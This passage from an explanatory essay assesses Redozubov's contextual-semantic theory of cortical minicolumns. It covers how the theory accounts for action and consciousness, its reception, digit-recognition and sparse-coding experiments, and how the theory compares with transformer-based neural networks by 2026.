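Redozubov and Klepikov also see a resemblance to Hierarchical Temporal Memory, Numenta's earlier theory, but say that minicolumns have an entirely different role in it. In Numenta's theory, a minicolumn represents a piece of the input, and which of its cells fire depends on what came before. "Context" therefore means the preceding sequence in Numenta's theory, but a rule that belongs to a whole minicolumn in Redozubov's.

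### From meaning to action

Redozubov and Klepikov use almost the same procedure to explain behaviour. A description of the current situation, S, reaches every minicolumn, but now each minicolumn's context is a model of one possible action. Minicolumn N predicts the situation S′<sub>N</sub> that would follow from its action. A "critic", an idea they take from engineering, compares the prediction with memory and gives it a value, V<sub>N</sub>(S′<sub>N</sub>). The brain then chooses the action with the highest value, or chooses randomly based on the values when it needs to explore. They think thought works the same way, except that it changes the brain's picture of the world instead of producing a movement.

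The critic has to judge whether an outcome is good, which the search for meaning doesn't do. Falling downstairs may match memory very well, but a person should still avoid it. Redozubov and Klepikov say the ability to judge outcomes comes from experience, but they don't explain how experience sets the values. Most plans also require looking more than one action ahead. If there are a thousand possible actions, there are 10<sup>30</sup> possible sequences of ten, and no zone could model them all in parallel.

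They also deny that the brain identifies a situation and then looks up what to do. But habits seem to work in much this way. Rats that have pressed a lever for food for long enough will often keep pressing it after experimenters have made them dislike the food, even though they should stop if they modelled the outcome each time.

### Does this explain consciousness?

Redozubov and Klepikov cite the lecture on consciousness, Part 14 of the video course, for an argument about physics. They suppose that universes evolve, and that this evolution produced the laws of our universe, including quantum mechanics, for a specific purpose. They argue that quantum mechanics makes the world finite, and therefore computable, because quantities come in separate steps instead of varying continuously.

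This fits Redozubov's preference for discrete descriptions but does little to support them. Quantum mechanics doesn't make every quantity discrete, since a free particle can have any energy in a continuous range. The brain's code also doesn't have to resemble the physics underneath it. Digital computers, for example, run on voltages that are practically continuous, but engineers treat them as zeros and ones. The claim that universes evolve towards a purpose would need separate evidence.

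Redozubov and Klepikov also cite recent work as confirming that quantum mechanics has a role in human decisions. That work fits equations from quantum theory to people's choices, but it doesn't show that quantum processes occur in neurons. The contextual-semantic model doesn't depend on such processes.

The rest of their paper is more relevant to consciousness. It proposes how a brain could select one interpretation from many, which is at least part of attention, and how it could model the future and choose an action. Dubrovsky (2019), in *"The Hard Problem of Consciousness". Theoretical solution of its main questions*, describes the hard problem as explaining how subjective experience is connected with brain processes. Redozubov and Klepikov's argument doesn't show why the functions they describe would involve experience. The 26-minicolumn zone selects an interpretation, and a chess program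 models moves and chooses the best, but few people think either feels anything.

Redozubov and Klepikov don't argue that a system with enough of these functions would have experiences, or that explaining the functions would leave nothing else to explain, though philosophers have defended both positions at length. They say only that a theory of emotions follows from the model, along with explanations of love and humour.

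None of this has to delay building strong AI. In *Brain, meaning and the end of the world*, Redozubov says that strong AI has no exact definition and that the best available definition is the Turing test, in which a judge asks questions to try to tell a computer from a person. A machine could pass that test whether or not it experienced anything.

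## How was the series received, and has its model been tested?

The size of the series' audience on Habr and YouTube is undocumented. Redozubov's talk at AGI 2020, a conference on artificial general intelligence, had nine views on Underline by July 2025. This is a poor guide to the lectures' popularity, because Underline is a site for academic conferences and Russian speakers could already watch his videos on YouTube.

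In early 2019, someone posted a link to True Brain Computing on Hacker News, an American forum for programmers, where it received 3 points and 7 comments. One reader asked for code and benchmark results, and said the ideas seemed to be a rediscovery of Numenta's. A member of the project replied that the group had run tests on handwritten digits and symbols, but that the results weren't ready to publish.

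The reader was only partly right about Numenta, whose minicolumns represent pieces of the input rather than ways of interpreting it. The request for benchmarks was fairer, because anyone can test Redozubov's claim on a computer without first establishing what happens on a dendrite. He claims that a system with contexts can recognise a thing after a change it has never seen that thing undergo.

### Handwritten digits

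Morzhakov and Redozubov had already published one such result in their 2017 paper. They tested their program on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and reported that it came close to the accuracy of a convolutional network and could learn from a small number of examples.

The accuracy is not very impressive, since by 1998 Yann LeCun's group had built a convolutional network that misread fewer than 1% of these digits. MNIST is also poorly suited to testing contexts, because the digits are centred, similar in size and mostly upright, so a program has little need to undo shifts and rotations. The result with few examples is more interesting because the theory predicts it. A program that has seen an upright 4, and knows how shapes change when they tilt, shouldn't need many tilted 4s to recognise one. But the minicolumns in this program were ordinary neural networks,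 so even a much better score wouldn't have been evidence for the waves or the receptor clusters.

The reply on Hacker News presumably referred to newer programs. In August 2025, more than six years later, Kashitsyn and Shabanov were still working on MNIST and on HASY, a collection of handwritten symbols. Both took part in early experiments in Redozubov's team, though they may not be continuing the same tests. They say they would have to solve problems with speed and representing colour before trying ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs. Engineers were using ImageNet to compare neural networks several years before the Habr series began.

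Redozubov and Klepikov refer readers to a web page of programs for the earlier series, "Logic of Thinking", and Kashitsyn and Shabanov offer supplementary materials for their work. Neither is a substitute for a score that readers could compare with those of other methods.

### A conference and a journal

Goertzel and colleagues, who edited the AGI 2020 proceedings, received 60 submissions. The programme committee accepted 22 long papers for talks and 17 for posters, so Redozubov and Klepikov's paper was among the 65% accepted. Underline's *The meaning of things as a concept of strong AI architecture* (2020) dates the talk to 24 June, during the online part of the conference.

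Most of the committee worked on artificial intelligence, and the papers they accepted ranged from AI safety to artificial creativity. Acceptance suggests that they thought the proposal worth discussing at a conference open to unusual ideas. It is much weaker evidence that the biology is right, since few of them specialized in the cortex.

The 2021 papers on formalising meaning appeared in *Онтология проектирования* ("Ontology of Designing"), a Russian journal. In *Formalization of the meaning. Part 1*, Redozubov proposes that each concept can have its own context, a point of view from which the description of the world changes. If that point of view gives an adequate interpretation, the thing the concept refers to is present. For example, someone could recognise a remark as a joke because it makes sense only as a joke, without checking it against a list of the features of jokes.

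A program could apply this criterion to thousands of examples and get each one right or wrong. Redozubov supports it with a formal model and known facts about the brain. These may show that the idea is coherent, but they can't show how often it gives the right answer.

The second part of the paper, on the space of contexts, does draw on a working program. Kashitsyn and Shabanov had implemented Redozubov's method for finding where activity concentrates in a space of codes, and one of the paper's figures shows it. They later replaced the method with their own.

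### What does the 2025 preprint test?

Kashitsyn and Shabanov cite four of Redozubov's papers and three of his popular series, including "Logic of Consciousness". They take from him the sparse, overlapping codes and the idea of arranging them on a map. Both came from his team, so their citations are weak evidence of wider academic interest.

They have also found problems in what they inherited. One is that combining just a few codes fills too many positions with ones. They say that codes work well in practice when no more than 25% of the positions hold a one. With 128 positions and 12 ones in each code, combining two unrelated codes fills about 18% of the positions, and combining three fills about 26%.

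Suppose a program gives each letter in each position its own random code, then codes a word by combining the codes for its letters. A ten-letter word would fill about 63% of the combined code. Each of the 250 letter-position pairs absent from the word would have about a 1 in 330 chance of seeming to be present, so about half of all ten-letter words would appear to contain at least one wrong letter.

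Kashitsyn and Shabanov deal with this by giving each 1 in a code a priority, which they call its colour. Some 1s show broad similarities and others show fine differences. When a combined code becomes too full, the program drops one kind or the other, depending on the task. This is sensible engineering, but it is their addition, and its success would be little evidence that Redozubov is right about the brain.

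Their main experiments use both the structure of Russian and English words and the immunohistochemical markers that pathologists use to stain particular proteins in tissue. The program first gives each item a code and places the codes on a flat map. It then swaps pairs of codes if this brings similar codes closer together. After many swaps, related items form clusters. The program covers the map with overlapping detectors, each of which responds to activity in one area. When a new word activates parts of the map, the detectors that respond provide its new code.

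Kashitsyn and Shabanov report that these new codes reflect the structure of the original material. This shows that the method can organise real data, a useful result for a self-funded project by two people. They don't compare the method with neural networks, saying the two approaches are too different for an easy comparison.

This difficulty seems overstated. Both kinds of system could, for instance, predict the grammatical form of words they hadn't seen before, and anyone could count the mistakes. Kashitsyn and Shabanov suggest feeding their codes into a neural language model, but point out that this would test the codes only as input, not the way they hope to process meaning.

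They describe the new codes as structural and say that the codes provide no semantic interpretation. The experiments therefore test ways of coding things and arranging the codes, but not the central claim of the series, that minicolumns find meaning by trying many contexts at once.

Kashitsyn and Shabanov also see a resemblance between their maps and the pinwheels of the visual cortex, and cautiously suggest that similar processes may produce both. Some of this resemblance comes from their encoding. They encode a circular quantity, such as an angle, by arranging the detectors around a central point. A map that groups the resulting codes by similarity can recover this arrangement as a pinwheel.

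They also say that their swapping procedure is very similar to one in a 2022 model of the visual cortex by Sohrab Najafian and colleagues. That model explains the maps by the density of incoming nerve fibres and the number of dimensions in the stimulus, without using Redozubov's contexts. If both theories predict pinwheels, finding them is little reason to prefer Redozubov's.

### The article about ancestors

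Redozubov's 2021 Habr article, *Brain, meaning and the end of the world*, is much stranger than the earlier ones. He promises to discuss recent research that shows the contextual-semantic model from an unexpected side, and says he is sure many readers will consider it insane. He extends the theory to how our ancestors understood meaning, and to the hints he thinks they left for us.

Redozubov calls the article research at the start, but by the end he says he wanted to provoke curiosity and wasn't trying to prove anything. If so, the article gives readers no additional reason to believe the model. It doesn't weaken the earlier articles, because their arguments don't depend on it. But it may have made the whole project harder for engineers to take seriously. The response of Habr's readers is undocumented.

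### Neural networks in 2026

In the same article, Redozubov says that a program can beat people at chess, Go or StarCraft without being strong AI, because it is only good at one thing. This fairly described the best-known successes when the Habr series began in 2016. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol that year could only play Go.

That description no longer fits neural networks. By December 2026, a single general-purpose model could hold a conversation, answer questions about pictures and often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Alexey Potapov and colleagues considered elementary-school maths olympiad tasks as a benchmark for artificial general intelligence in the AGI 2020 proceedings, which Goertzel and colleagues edited. Neural networks have since gone far beyond school contests, and in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis,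 which had been open since 1859.

Neural networks have also passed a version of the Turing test, which Redozubov considers the best available definition of strong AI. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a computer at the same time, then decide which was which. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a particular persona. Redozubov could reasonably object that five minutes is too short, or that the Turing test was never a very good definition, but he would then need to propose another standard.

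This is strong evidence against the idea that strong AI needs a model like his. In *Formalization of the meaning. Part 1*, Redozubov argues that the contextual-semantic approach is necessary both to explain the brain and to create strong AI. In 2020, he and Klepikov also complained that the usual methods relied on ideas about the brain more than half a century old, and worked because of enormous computing power. Their history is largely right, but it turned out to be a poor reason to expect those methods to fail. The networks kept improving as engineers added more computing power and data, along with better designs and training.

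Large language models have learned to handle the ambiguity that motivated the theory of contexts. Most of them are transformers, networks that adjust their representation of each word according to the other words in the text. They do this with many "attention heads", each of which applies its own learned transformation to the same input. Redozubov could see a resemblance between these heads and minicolumns. But a transformer combines its heads' results instead of selecting the interpretation that best matches memory, and the heads don't each hold a full copy of that memory. A network can therefore learn to interpret "bank" differently in different conversations without the arrangement Redozubov proposes.

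Kashitsyn and Shabanov acknowledge that the success of transformers makes it harder to offer something new. They now consider a discrete version of the transformer their most promising task. They have programmed some of its parts, including an attention mechanism, but haven't yet built a complete model.

Their remaining objections to neural networks are more modest, and some are good. A language model's connections usually stop changing once its developers release it. The model can look up a new fact in a database, but Kashitsyn and Shabanov argue that this differs from learning through experience, as a person does. They conclude that neural networks are "fundamentally incapable" of learning to the same extent as humans. This goes much too far, because engineers can train a network further after release. Doing so without damaging old knowledge is difficult, but that may be a practical problem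 rather than a permanent limit.

They also point out that language models make up plausible facts. The leading models still do this in late 2026, though some do it far less than others. Kashitsyn and Shabanov expect their approach to avoid the problem by checking each answer against memory, but they don't have a working language model, so they can't measure how often it would be wrong. The possibility of learning from much less data might be a better argument for continuing their work, since a method that did so would be valuable even if it never matched the largest networks.

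The success of neural networks doesn't count against Redozubov's account of the cortex. Engineers train transformers on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and the resulting models can be intelligent without working like a brain. It could still be true that waves carry information across the cortex and that each minicolumn has its own context.
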